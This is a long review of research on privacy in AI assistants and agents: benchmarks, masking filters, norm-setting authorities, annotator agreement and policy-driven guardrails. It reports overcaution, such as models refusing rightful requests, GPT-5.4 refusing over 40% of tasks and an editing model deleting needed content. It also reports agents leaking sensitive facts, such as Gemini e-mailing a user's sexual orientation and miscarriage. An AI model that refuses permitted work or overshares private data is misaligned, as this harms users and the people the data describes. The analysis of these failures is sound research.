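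The character's way of reasoning also affected how often it disclosed information. By default, it considered what someone like it would do in the situation, and it disclosed information in 2 of the 27 conversations where the information was relevant only to a role the asker held outside the conversation. When Ebead and colleagues had it choose whichever action best served its goal, it did so in 15. In one of these, a farmer is planning an irrigation system with a consultant who also works on tax compliance for agricultural grants. The consultant mentions grant paperwork, and the farmer hands over a tax number because this seems the quickest way to get funding, although the plan never included applying for a grant.

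The 27 conversations in each row come from only nine scenarios, which the researchers ran three times each. The askers' goals also differ between rows, since an asker who isn't entitled to the information aims to extract it and may keep pressing, while an entitled asker has an honest task. Persistence, as well as the real need, may therefore explain some of the 16 disclosures. The models were also playing ordinary people, so a clinic's assistant instructed to protect records might behave differently.

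Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters in the simulation, even in a scenario where a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. It described the set-up as social engineering, an attempt to trick someone into giving up information. Ebead and colleagues report these refusals separately because declining to take part in a simulation isn't the same as a character deciding to withhold something.

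### Masking only what a question doesn't need

A system can also withhold too much before the model sees the prompt, if a filter masks details the model needs. When a manager asks whether a candidate suits a senior research job, the filter can safely remove the candidate's phone number, but if it also removes their degrees and work history, the model can't answer.

In *PII-Bench*, a prompt contains a set of personal items E, and answering the question requires a smaller set E_q. The system has to find both sets and mask everything in E that isn't in E_q.

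Models were much less accurate at identifying the second set. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.89 for finding all the personal data in descriptions of one person and identifying its type and whom it belonged to. With a plain instruction, it scored 0.63 for picking out the items that the question required, compared with 0.95 for trained human participants. The tests took place in January and February 2025, so newer models may do better.

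Part of the difficulty was finding the items. When GPT-4o received a list of candidates to choose from, its relevance score rose to 0.84.

The benchmark's authors also compared three ways of preparing 200 descriptions. The privacy score is the share of personal data masked, and the utility score measures how good the answers were compared with answers to the original text:

| Method | Privacy | Utility |
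|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mask all personal data | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Mask only what the question doesn't need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Selective masking kept most of the usefulness and hid most of the data, but the comparison seems to have used the correct labels instead of a model's guesses. The average description in the benchmark contains 13.3 personal items, of which the question needs 2.3, so masking exactly the right ones would give a privacy score of 0.83. Masking all the data earned a perfect 1.00, which a real detector would be unlikely to achieve. If the comparison did use the correct labels, it shows what selective masking could achieve with perfect judgement, and a filter with GPT-4o's F1 of 0.63 for relevance would do worse.

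### Refusals that follow the type of data

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial AI services that remember facts about their users: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026, they gave accounts on each service invented personal histories with about 83 facts, then tried to get the facts back. They applied pressure in some prompts, for example by demanding a value within 60 seconds.

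Under these prompts, the services' explicit refusal rate was highest for identifiers such as passport and phone numbers, at 31.3%, compared with 4.8% for preferences. The difference could partly reflect the fact that the services had stored fewer identifiers than other facts. Jarin and colleagues think it shows that the services detect a privacy concern more readily when information identifies someone than when it describes their life.

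The study treats every disclosure as a leak, even though the requests came from the account that had supplied the facts. Refusing to give out the account owner's phone number would be over-withholding if the owner was asking, but right if someone else had picked up the owner's unlocked laptop.

Jarin and colleagues varied the recipient in a smaller experiment, in which Gemini could send e-mails. Each account belonged to one of two invented people. Gemini put at least 59 of the stored facts into messages to an outside recipient at least once, though nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. Identifiers remained largely protected, with an exposure rate of 10%, but the e-mails revealed that the user had come out as gay and then lost contact with their family, and had needed emergency treatment after a miscarriage. This demonstration covered one service and used prompts designed to trigger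 the disclosures, but it shows that protecting identifiers can leave more damaging information exposed.

Most of these benchmarks use invented private people, so they can't measure how often an AI system refuses a harmless question about a public figure, such as where a president was born.

### Does better privacy make a system less useful?

Fu and colleagues conclude that conveying more of the essential content often goes with leaking more sensitive information. Across the models and types of recipient in CI-Work, the correlation between conveyance and violations was 0.39. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 also conveyed more essential content and leaked more. But Goel and Gurevych found instructions that improved both privacy and usefulness, and *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy and usefulness as aligned.

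The correlation between conveyance and violations in CI-Work is weaker evidence than it seems. It is about 0.59 across the nine models' averages in the table above, but drops to about 0.15 without the two DeepSeek models, which conveyed the least. Conveying very little does prevent violations, but among the seven models that conveyed enough to be useful (at least 87% of the essential content), violation rates ranged from 21% to 51%. Fu and colleagues also note that some combinations of model and recipient did well on both measures.

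The experiments that changed a system's instructions or data are a better test, and they produced different results:

| Benchmark | Change | Wrongful disclosure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI-Work | GPT-5 considers whether each item suits the recipient | Violations: 27.8% → 22.1% | Conveyance: 93.0% → 84.9% |
| AgentCIBench | Agents first state who the recipient is and which norms apply | Leakage among attempted tasks: 51.7% → 16.2% | Utility: 63.2% → 86.3% |
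| AgentCIBench | A separate model edits each draft | Leakage: 37.7% → 10.2% | Utility: 63.3% → 22.5% |
| SPILLAGE | Someone removes irrelevant personal data beforehand | Not comparable | Task success: up by as much as 17.9 points |

The first two changes are similar, but the agents had very different starting scores. GPT-5 already conveyed 93% of the essential content in CI-Work, so its score could rise by at most 7 points. The three models in the AgentCIBench experiment averaged 63%, and one of them, GPT-5.4, had refused over 40% of the tasks. An instruction on how to complete a task safely could reduce its refusals and leaks at the same time.

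The form of the data may also matter. AgentCIBench gives the agent separate entries in a calendar or list, so it can leave one out without affecting the others. CI-Work mixes sensitive and harmless content within longer documents, such as meeting transcripts, so an agent that skips a doubtful passage may omit something the recipient needs. AgentCIBench also searched for scenarios that provoke leaks, which left more room for improvement than a random sample of requests would have.

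Roh and colleagues tested agents that shop on Amazon and eBay for users whose prompts mix relevant and irrelevant facts. In their main example, a user with diabetes wants affordable glucose test strips and also mentions being divorced. An agent can reveal such facts to a website through its clicks as well as its typing. On Amazon, one agent based on GPT-4o directly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times by clicking and navigating and 182 times in typed text, so a filter that checked only the text would have missed most of these disclosures.

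When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts before the agent started, its success rate rose in most settings. The largest gain was 17.9 percentage points, on Amazon with prompts written as a chat. They also report an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4% for one type of agent, but their detailed results imply a starting point of about 92%. The agent couldn't reveal the removed facts because it never received them, so they didn't need to measure the privacy gain.

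However, the benchmark's makers had already labelled which facts were irrelevant, and a real filter would have to work that out. Some of the labels are also questionable. The makers labelled the income of the user who wants affordable strips as irrelevant, although it gives some idea of what "affordable" means. If a filter removed the income, the success measure might not show the loss, because for this type of agent the measure relies on the agent's own report that it completed the task.

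Making a system more cautious in general seems to reduce its usefulness. In Ebead and colleagues' conversations, the sceptical personality reduced wrongful disclosures from 18 to 15 but also led the character to refuse five of the 27 rightful requests. A system can improve on both counts only if it gets better at telling rightful requests from wrongful ones.

In two AgentCIBench experiments, instructions to the agents and a separate editing model reduced overall leakage to similar levels, 12.5% to 15.4% with the instructions and 10.2% with the editor. The agents had the user's request, but the editor did not, and it often deleted items that the recipient needed. As a result, utility rose with every instruction and fell by almost two-thirds with the editor.

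Instructions don't always help an agent distinguish what to share from what to withhold. When Roh and colleagues told a shopping agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small test with 13 invented users. They suspect the instruction drew the model's attention to the facts it was supposed to ignore.

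## Who decides what is appropriate, and how far do the judges agree?

Suppose a nurse at Dana Whitfield's clinic lives next door to Whitfield. A privacy check can't determine whether the nurse may open Whitfield's record until somebody has set a rule. That could be someone such as lawmakers, the clinic, the developer of the AI model, the nurse, or Whitfield. Researchers can also survey the public about what it expects.

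### Six possible authorities

The law comes first where it gives a definite answer, but it often leaves a choice. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Conductor* that HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record but doesn't necessarily specify which nurse may read which patient's record. The law can also permit things that people reasonably resent. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) note in *Position*.

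The clinic can fill the gap that HIPAA leaves. It knows which patients each nurse looks after, and patients can complain to it if something goes wrong. But its rules may not be good. It might let every nurse read every record because that makes shifts easier to cover, and Whitfield could fairly object to the neighbour's access. Thornton and colleagues designed software that enforces whatever policy an organisation or regulator supplies, and they treat the quality of that policy as a separate question.

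The nurse can explain why the record is needed, but a rule that allowed every request would protect nobody. Users have a stronger claim over information about themselves. If Whitfield tells an assistant to send a symptom diary to the doctor, sending it is normally appropriate. But users often give instructions about other people, like the manager in CI-Work who tells an agent to mention an employee's HR case.

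Whitfield, as the subject of the information, can settle many cases by consenting or objecting. This authority also has limits, since doctors must report certain diseases whether or not the patient agrees.

Surveys are useful where nobody has written a rule, because they can show that a new practice would surprise people. But they record expectations, not rights. Even if 90% of respondents had no objection to a neighbour reading their records, Whitfield might still have a good reason to object. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and consider surveys a starting point for finding out what the norms are.

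It seems sensible for the clinic to let the law set the outer limits, to write more specific rules within them, and to give patients a way to object. A survey could then help it spot rules that patients wouldn't expect.

### What model developers publish

A model developer sets defaults for many deployments at once, so its rules have to be general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment to safeguarding people's privacy when they interact with AI.

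The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises a more specific rule from an earlier version of the spec. It classed sensitive personal data as "restricted content", which the model shouldn't generate but may transform if the user supplies it. If Whitfield pasted in a letter about a diagnosis and asked for a translation, the model could help, whereas a filter that blocked every diagnosis would prevent this. But the neighbour could paste in the same letter after finding it in the wrong letterbox, and the rule as summarised doesn't distinguish the two users.

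According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company wants its Claude models to help the people they work with or on behalf of, and society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. If the neighbour asked a Claude-based assistant for Whitfield's record, this broad aim would be a reason to consider Whitfield's interests as well as the nurse's. But only the clinic's records would show whether the clinic had assigned that nurse to Whitfield.

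### Where benchmark labels come from

Benchmark builders also have to choose an authority, because every test case must be labeled with the right answer. ConfAIde uses survey responses, while GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist use HIPAA. PrivacyLens combines regulations with answers from crowd workers, and PrivaCI-Bench includes cases from court rulings.

A court ruling has more authority than a crowd worker's opinion, but the disputes that reach court are a small and unusual sample. Thornton and colleagues tested six models on 214 HIPAA cases from PrivaCI-Bench, 20 of which were prohibited disclosures. GPT-5.4 mini was the most accurate, at 87.8%, but it labelled 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures as permitted. A model that wrongly permitted all 20 but got the other 194 cases right would have scored higher, at 90.7%.

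Other builders have language models write both the scenarios and the labels. For CI-Work, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write essential and sensitive items for each workplace task. The model then classified each item as essential, sensitive or ambiguous without seeing the intended label. If its answer didn't match that label, it rewrote the item and tried again. This makes the labels cleaner but tends to remove borderline items, which people would find hardest to judge.

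Fu and colleagues then asked three office workers with corporate privacy training to check 25 of the 125 tasks. The workers saw 200 items in random order, without the labels, and decided whether sharing each one would be appropriate. They agreed with the labels 95.0%, 91.5% and 82.5% of the time. On average, each worker disagreed with about one label in ten, or nearly one per eight-item task. A message counts as a violation if it shares even one sensitive item, so a single doubtful label can turn an acceptable message into a violation. A difference of two or three percentage points between models therefore doesn't mean much.

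### How kappa corrects for chance

People can agree often simply because most items have the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for this:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

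Suppose two annotators agree on 85 of 100 items. If each of them calls half the items appropriate, they would agree on half by chance:

- p_e = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50
- κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

If each of them calls 90 of the items appropriate, chance explains nearly all of the agreement:

- p_e = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82
- κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

The two people who checked REDACT's sensitivity tiers agreed 90.5% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.25 because kappa corrects for chance agreement. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 87% of the items by chance. Fleiss' kappa makes the same kind of correction for three or more annotators.

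### Was it disclosed, and should it have been?

A benchmark needs judgements about whether an item should have been shared and whether the AI system shared it. People probably agree more easily about the second, because they can point to the words in the message.

AgentCIBench seems to support this. Goel and Gurevych score each output with a program that looks for the listed items and a language model that catches paraphrases. On a sample of 10% of the benchmark, two people independently agreed with this scorer at a kappa of 0.89. When a model from another company replaced the original judge, 99.8% of the leakage verdicts stayed the same.

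These figures concern what an output contained. Goel and Gurevych fixed the lists of required and forbidden items when they built each scenario. They also checked a sample of scenarios by hand to see whether the set-up was plausible, the request sounded natural and the listed items were actually in the apps. Neither the figures nor the checks test whether the forbidden items should have been forbidden. For example, people could agree that an agent mentioned the plumber in Nora's status update and still disagree about whether it should have.

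CI-Work allows a more direct comparison, because Fu and colleagues drew on the same three office workers for both questions:

| Measure | Should the item be shared? | Did the message use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the model and each person | 82.5% to 95.0% | 83.0% to 91.0% |
| Average agreement between two people | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.685 | 0.658 |

The people agreed about equally well on both. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 had already rewritten many of the items that were hard to classify. Another is that agents paraphrase. For example, if a message told Ethan that his promotion depended on better code, people could reasonably disagree about whether it revealed that his manager might delay the promotion.

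The model judge disagreed with the majority of the three people in 43 cases, and in 38 of them it missed a disclosure that the majority saw. Fu and colleagues therefore describe their leakage rates as lower bounds.

### The vocabulary without the norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that much research on language models borrows the terms of contextual integrity and leaves out the theory's account of norms. They compared nine papers with four of its principles:

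| Principle | Papers that follow it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 |
| An ethical assessment tests whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the papers specified the sender, the recipient and the other parameters, but took the judgment of what was appropriate from a statute, a survey or a general instruction such as "share information that can help with the task". They also tended to use "context" to mean the details of one task rather than a whole social setting such as health care.

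Shvartzshnaider and Duddu see some value in the nine papers. They accept that parts of the framework can be useful for checking legal compliance or measuring preferences, provided that researchers describe the result that way. Passing a HIPAA test shows that a model can apply HIPAA, which may be what a clinic wants to know, but it doesn't show that the model can protect privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

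Some benchmark builders had already limited their claims. Three of the nine papers deliberately did not address whether norms are legitimate. In one of these, CI-Bench, some of the authors labelled the scenarios themselves and acknowledged that their labels might not reflect norms. Fu and colleagues, who later built CI-Work, write that privacy norms "follow a distribution rather than a single truth" and that some disagreement is to be expected. They advise organisations to check CI-Work's results against their own policies before relying on them for compliance.

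This is a fair defence of a benchmark that compares models, but it also suggests a better label. If two of three annotators think a disclosure is inappropriate, the benchmark could record the split and give the item less weight. A clinic can't do the same, because it has to either show the nurse the record or refuse.

The critique is also more convincing about what is missing than about how to supply it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that researchers, government representatives and industry professionals deliberate about norms, then assess new information flows using Nissenbaum's ethical evaluation. That could work for one hospital's policy on talking to relatives, but it would be very slow for the 1,000 items in CI-Work. They also give no example of a benchmark that satisfies all four principles.

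Ganesh and colleagues build on this critique in their case against all-purpose tools for protecting prompts. More than half of the 31 papers they reviewed didn't discuss the limitations of the proposed method. They consider the objection that an imperfect general tool is better than none, since users who had to choose a different tool for every context might not choose any. They answer that a false sense of security can lead people to share more than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but their review of papers and tools can't show how often it happens. They recommend evaluating privacy tools in the setting where people will use them, which would also make it easier to identify whose norms apply.

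### The same question in different words

A developer could skip these debates and ask a language model whether each disclosure was appropriate, if the model's judgement were reliable enough. An earlier study by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, tested how stable such judgements are. They asked GPT-4o mini and six versions of an open model, Tulu 2, to rate disclosures by smart home devices and fitness trackers on a five-point scale of acceptability. They reworded the question up to ten times and listed the five answers in three orders.

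Every model's ratings varied with the order of the answers, and all except GPT-4o mini's also varied considerably with the wording. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain these differences. Ratings also varied with model size. The smaller Tulu models rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send its owner's heart rate to immediate family in an emergency, while the larger ones rated it strongly acceptable.

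For the smart-device questions, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu kept a model's rating only when it was the same for most versions of a question. This makes the results more reproducible, but a model can be consistently wrong, and the method discards the cases where the model's ratings vary most. In their later review, they found that none of the nine papers had controlled for rewording or for the order of the answers.

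These models are small and old by today's standards. Thornton and colleagues tested six newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and found that their answers varied even when the wording stayed the same. Each model labelled 105 synthetic clinic documents five times, giving each document a sensitivity category and a list of roles that could receive it. A simple program then applied the labels to 2,520 possible requests. Between 13 and 124 of the decisions changed across the five runs, depending on the model. The Anthropic models ran at their default settings, which may have added some randomness. But 13 to 40 decisions still changed for the OpenAI models, which ran with randomness turned down where possible.

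The models chose the same sensitivity category as a human expert for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the same list of recipients for only 23% to 80%. GPT-5.4 did best on the categories and worst on the recipients. Its labels led to the wrongful release of 9 records and the refusal of 100 of the 259 requests that the expert's policy allowed. Claude Sonnet 5's labels led to the wrongful release of 64 records and the refusal of 34 allowed requests. Taking a majority vote of its five runs raised the number of wrongly released records to 66, more than in any single run.

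Only one person wrote the policy, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Disagreement doesn't explain the changes between runs, because a model that gives two different answers about the same request must be wrong in one of them. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a person or body who can be held responsible should decide who receives each document. A reader can tell from a document's text that it contains a diagnosis, but not which staff the clinic wants to have access.

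### When the information is about two people

Consent from one person may not be enough if the information also concerns someone else. Researchers call this interdependent privacy. Hussain and colleagues cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which survey takers agreed to share their Facebook data and the company also obtained data about their friends without the friends' knowledge.

Hussain and colleagues' benchmark, IDP-Bench, tests whether models notice the other people involved. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to rewrite scenarios from PrivacyLens so that each concerned several people. They then asked eight open models about 97 scenarios. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Naming the additional people was harder, and only the larger Llama model reached about 80%.

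The two largest Qwen models also gave the right answer at least 91% of the time when asked whether sharing the information was appropriate. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. In a follow-up with 17 scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smallest model got exactly the scores that answering "no" every time would produce: 100% on appropriateness, and 0% on whether the data belonged to several people, where the right answer was always "yes".

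The larger models did well on both questions, so they weren't answering "no" to everything, though they may still have treated sharing as generally inappropriate. Across all eight models, accuracy on appropriateness hardly depended on whether a model had correctly identified the other people in the scenario. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the models may be applying a general awareness of privacy norms instead of working out who would be affected.

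The scenarios have had little human checking. The model that wrote them also judged whether they were realistic examples of interdependent privacy, and approved all 100. Automated checks then removed three that were incomplete. Hussain and colleagues reviewed only a sample by hand, and acknowledge that the benchmark needs larger-scale human validation.

It also needs cases where sharing is right. Suppose Whitfield gives the clinic a sister's phone number as an emergency contact without asking her first. Few people would object, because the clinic needs someone to call. If the clinic used the number to advertise to her, she would have good reason to complain. Requiring everyone's consent would let the sister block the emergency contact, while requiring only Whitfield's would let Whitfield approve the advertising. The clinic could avoid both problems by accepting the number and using it only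 in an emergency.

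## How can a check be given the norms of the deployment it guards?

The clinic may decide to use the sister's phone number only in an emergency, but a detector that scans outgoing messages can't apply that decision unless somebody gives it the rule, and usually some facts about the request as well. The main ways of doing this differ in how much context the check can use:

| Method | Context the check can use |
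|---|---|
| Allowlist or exclusion | Known strings and patterns |
| Fine-tuning | Distinctions that show in the text, learned from local examples |
| Second model pass | The rest of the document |
| Retrieved policy text | The document and outside rules that apply to it |
| Written policy at run time | The deployment's own rules, plus any facts the developer supplies |
| Enforcement around the model | Logins, staff assignments and consent records |

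### Allowlists and local training

An allowlist contains values that the check should ignore. If the clinic adds its switchboard number, the check leaves that number unmasked in every message, which is fine because anybody may have it. Adding Dana Whitfield's number would let it through to both the doctor and the employer.

Some products let the developer change the settings for each request. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guardrail (software that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI model) that accepts a list of categories and a sensitivity threshold with every call. A clinic's software, for example, could switch off the data leakage category whenever a doctor signs in. The check would then take the recipient into account, but only crudely, because the doctor could also receive the records of other doctors' patients.

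Fine-tuning can teach a detector a local label policy. For example, it raised Privacy Filter's F1 on the SPY collection from 0.545 to 0.962. But the policy is then stored only in the model's weights, where administrators cannot read or edit it.

### A second pass over the document

An address in a table of companies is usually harmless, but the same address in a table of patients isn't. Telkamp and Hulsebos designed a method called detect-then-reflect for such cases. It processes a table one column at a time:

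```
type ← DetectType(values)
if type is on the list of sensitive types:
    p ← P(sensitive | type, rest of the document)
    flag the column if p > t
else:
    do not flag the column
```

The first step is ordinary type detection. The second estimates the probability p that the column is sensitive in this particular table and compares it with a threshold t. Because the second step only considers columns the first has flagged, it can cancel a flag but can't add one.

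Telkamp and Hulsebos hand-labelled 2,061 columns from 66 real tables and tested the method on them. For detection, a language model read each column's name and five of its values. For reflection, it read the headers and five rows of the whole table, then rated the column non-sensitive, moderately sensitive or highly sensitive. Either of the two higher ratings counted as sensitive.

| System | Precision without reflection | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
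|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | – |
| Presidio | 0.52 | – | 0.62 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For every 100 sensitive columns, reflection reduced Qwen3 14B's false alarms by about 38 and added 3 misses. This is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. A publisher about to put medical data online might reasonably think a miss is much worse than that, and keep the flags for a person to review.

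Reflection did not produce the paper's headline gain in recall, 94% against 63% for existing tools. Qwen3 14B's recall was already 97% before reflection, because the model was better at recognising types.

Telkamp and Hulsebos got their best F1, 0.88, by using Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 synthetic columns, to detect types and GPT-4o-mini to reflect. Precision was 0.90 and recall 0.86. When they used reflection without type detection, Qwen3 14B's F1 stayed at 0.82 but its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so the detection step seems to be worth having mainly where misses matter.

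Among the remaining errors, most models labeled columns of generic ID numbers as harmless and often labeled columns of names as sensitive when human labelers had not. Qwen3 14B was also slower than Google DLP. It took 1.62 seconds per column compared with 0.16, so scanning all 2,061 columns in sequence would take about 56 minutes instead of five and a half.

Detect-then-reflect doesn't take the recipient as an input. It doesn't need to on an open data portal, where the recipient is always the public, but it would need to for the clinic's messages.

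### Retrieving the rules that apply

The rest of a table may not be enough either. A hospital's coordinates can be harmless in one country and dangerous in a war zone. Telkamp and Hulsebos's second method, retrieve-then-detect, looks for relevant rules outside the document first:

```
rules ← Retrieve(values, outside sources)
p ← P(sensitive | rules)
flag the data if p > t
```

This version has no fixed list of types, so it can flag data that isn't about a person at all.

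They tried it with staff of the United Nations' humanitarian data centre. The outside sources were information sharing protocols, which set out how sensitive different kinds of data are in a particular country's crisis. The software chose a protocol by country, or a default template if the country had none. A language model then read the table's headers, five of its rows and the relevant rules, and had to cite the passage that supported its rating.

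The test used 23 datasets. Nine were synthetic and contained sensitive data, while the other 14 were real and didn't. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | False alarms without rules | False alarms with rules | Sensitive datasets missed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 5 | 0 |

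(Fifteen false alarms would require 24 datasets, so one of the paper's figures must be slightly off.)

GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 0.47 to 0.69, and it still caught every sensitive dataset. Gemma 3 12B's precision fell from 0.53 to 0.50, a difference of one dataset. Qwen3 8B raised fewer false alarms but missed two of the nine sensitive datasets, having missed none before. The test shows that retrieved rules can help some models, but it has too few datasets to show much about how often they do. It also favours the method, because the researchers built the sensitive datasets to match the protocols that the software later retrieved.

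Two humanitarian data experts found the model's explanations accurate and useful for reviewing data by hand. One explanation cited a rule about facilities such as schools and water points as grounds for publishing suppliers' countries. The rule doesn't quite fit, but a reviewer can see that from the citation and overrule the model.

### Classifiers that read a policy

An organisation that already knows which rules apply can give them to a classifier directly. An ordinary guardrail estimates P(y | x), the probability of a verdict y given a text x. A classifier with a run-time policy estimates P(y | r, x), where r is a set of written rules, so the organisation can change the rules without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. In the set-up that *CourtGuard* (2026) describes, the policy goes in the developer message and the text to be judged goes in the user message.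 *SingGuard* (2026) starts from a built-in policy that a developer can narrow, expand or replace for each use.

The model doing the check has to learn to read rules instead of memorising categories. To train DynaGuard, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules, expanded them to 5,000 using language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Other models wrote conversations for the policies. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. A conversation failed if it broke any rule. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard beat GPT-4o-mini on the researchers' own test, whose rules did not appear in the training data.

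Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SafePyramid*. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, and asked models to list every rule a conversation broke. In one privacy example, a chatbot gives advice on using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires a disclaimer, an exception waives it when the user has an urgent deadline, and a further condition requires written consent if the user wants to include location data.

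The percentages below show how often a model listed exactly the right rules, across all ten areas:

| Model | About 16 separate rules | About 29 rules with exceptions and conditions | About 33 rules in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
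| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of 16 rules independently with 96% accuracy would get all of them right only 52% of the time. If rules are judged independently, the longer policies alone would cause about the drop seen in GPT-5.5, from 54% to 35%. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard would score about 18% on the second set, but it scored 2%, so the exceptions and conditions must have caused additional errors.

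Its score recovered to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached. An organisation using such a classifier should therefore probably write each rule together with its exceptions and ask about the rules separately. That takes more computing time. A common way for models to fail was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, while ignoring other details that ruled it out. In a privacy check, that mistake releases data. (All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.)

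Speed matters too if a check runs before every action. *LPG* (2026) reports that its guardrail, which reasons without producing text, ran more than ten times faster than guardrails that write out their reasoning. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built Jev-Guard, a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning and averages 58 milliseconds per verdict. It chooses one policy from a tree of 73 and then judges the action under that policy. The software that calls it has to specify the kind of review and, for legal compliance, which law applies.

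Jev-Guard was right on 89.6% of 3,105 cases about EU data protection law but only 39.3% of 107 cases about HIPAA. Always giving the more common of the two possible answers would have been right on at least 50% of the HIPAA cases.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model follows a changed rule by editing rules on subjects such as permitted recipients and how long a company may keep data. The edits reversed the right answer for 30 actions and left it unchanged for another 30. The model judges separately whether an action is compliant and whether it is safe. Its compliance verdict was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 reversed actions and for all 30 of the others. Its safety verdict followed all 30 reversals but was wrong on six of the unchanged actions, where the model kept calling a legal 14-day retention period unsafe. So an administrator can't assume that a model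 will apply a new rule just because the rule is in its policy.

Administrators could also wrongly expect a policy change in Jev-Guard's tree to block an action. A separate permission check decides whether an action goes ahead, and it doesn't use the policies in the tree. Hu and colleagues designed it this way so that, for example, an investigator can save a phishing e-mail that the model classifies as unsafe. But if a clinic tightens a privacy rule in the tree, Jev-Guard's warnings will change while the agent goes on sending the same data.

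### A gate outside the model

Privacy Conductor, the software that Thornton and colleagues designed to enforce whatever policy an organisation supplies, takes the decision away from the model. An AI assistant can reach the organisation's documents only through a gate, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. The assistant can't reveal a document that the gate never gave it. Each document has a label, written in advance, which covers the parameters of contextual integrity as follows:

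| Parameter | How the gate handles it |
|---|---|
| Sender | Always the document store |
| Recipient | The requester's role, compared with a list of permitted roles on the label |
| Subject | The patient, compared with a list of patients assigned to the requester |
| Information type | A sensitivity tier, such as clinical or financial |
| Transmission principle | Recorded on the label, but enforced only through the role and assignment checks |

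For each request, the gate goes through these steps:

```
deny if the requester has no active role
deny if the role has no authority in the current context
deny if the role is not on the document's list
deny if the document requires an assignment to its subject
     and the requester has none
otherwise permit
```

The second step means that a doctor who is acting as an administrator doesn't get a doctor's access.

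Organisations have used similar gates for decades. Role-based access control gives everyone with the same role the same access, so any doctor could open any patient's chart. Attribute-based access control can use other facts about the person, the document and the circumstances, including whether this doctor treats this patient. Thornton and colleagues accept that their mechanism isn't new and that an attribute-based system could express the same rules. Their contribution is to put the gate between the model and the documents, require an accountable person or body to write the policy, and prevent the wording of a request from affecting the answer.

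The gate's answers matched the policy on all 2,520 test requests to the synthetic clinic. Since the program only applies the labels, this shows that it was built correctly but doesn't show that the policy was good. The breakdown does show the value of the assignment list. Of the 626 requests from people with a suitable role, 367 came from someone who wasn't assigned to the patient. A system that checked only roles would have released those records.

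When language models wrote the labels instead, the labels caused wrongful releases and refusals. Thornton and colleagues traced every wrongful release to the list of permitted roles rather than the sensitivity tier. They suggest a model could draft the descriptive parts of a label while a responsible person approves the roles, though they haven't tested this.

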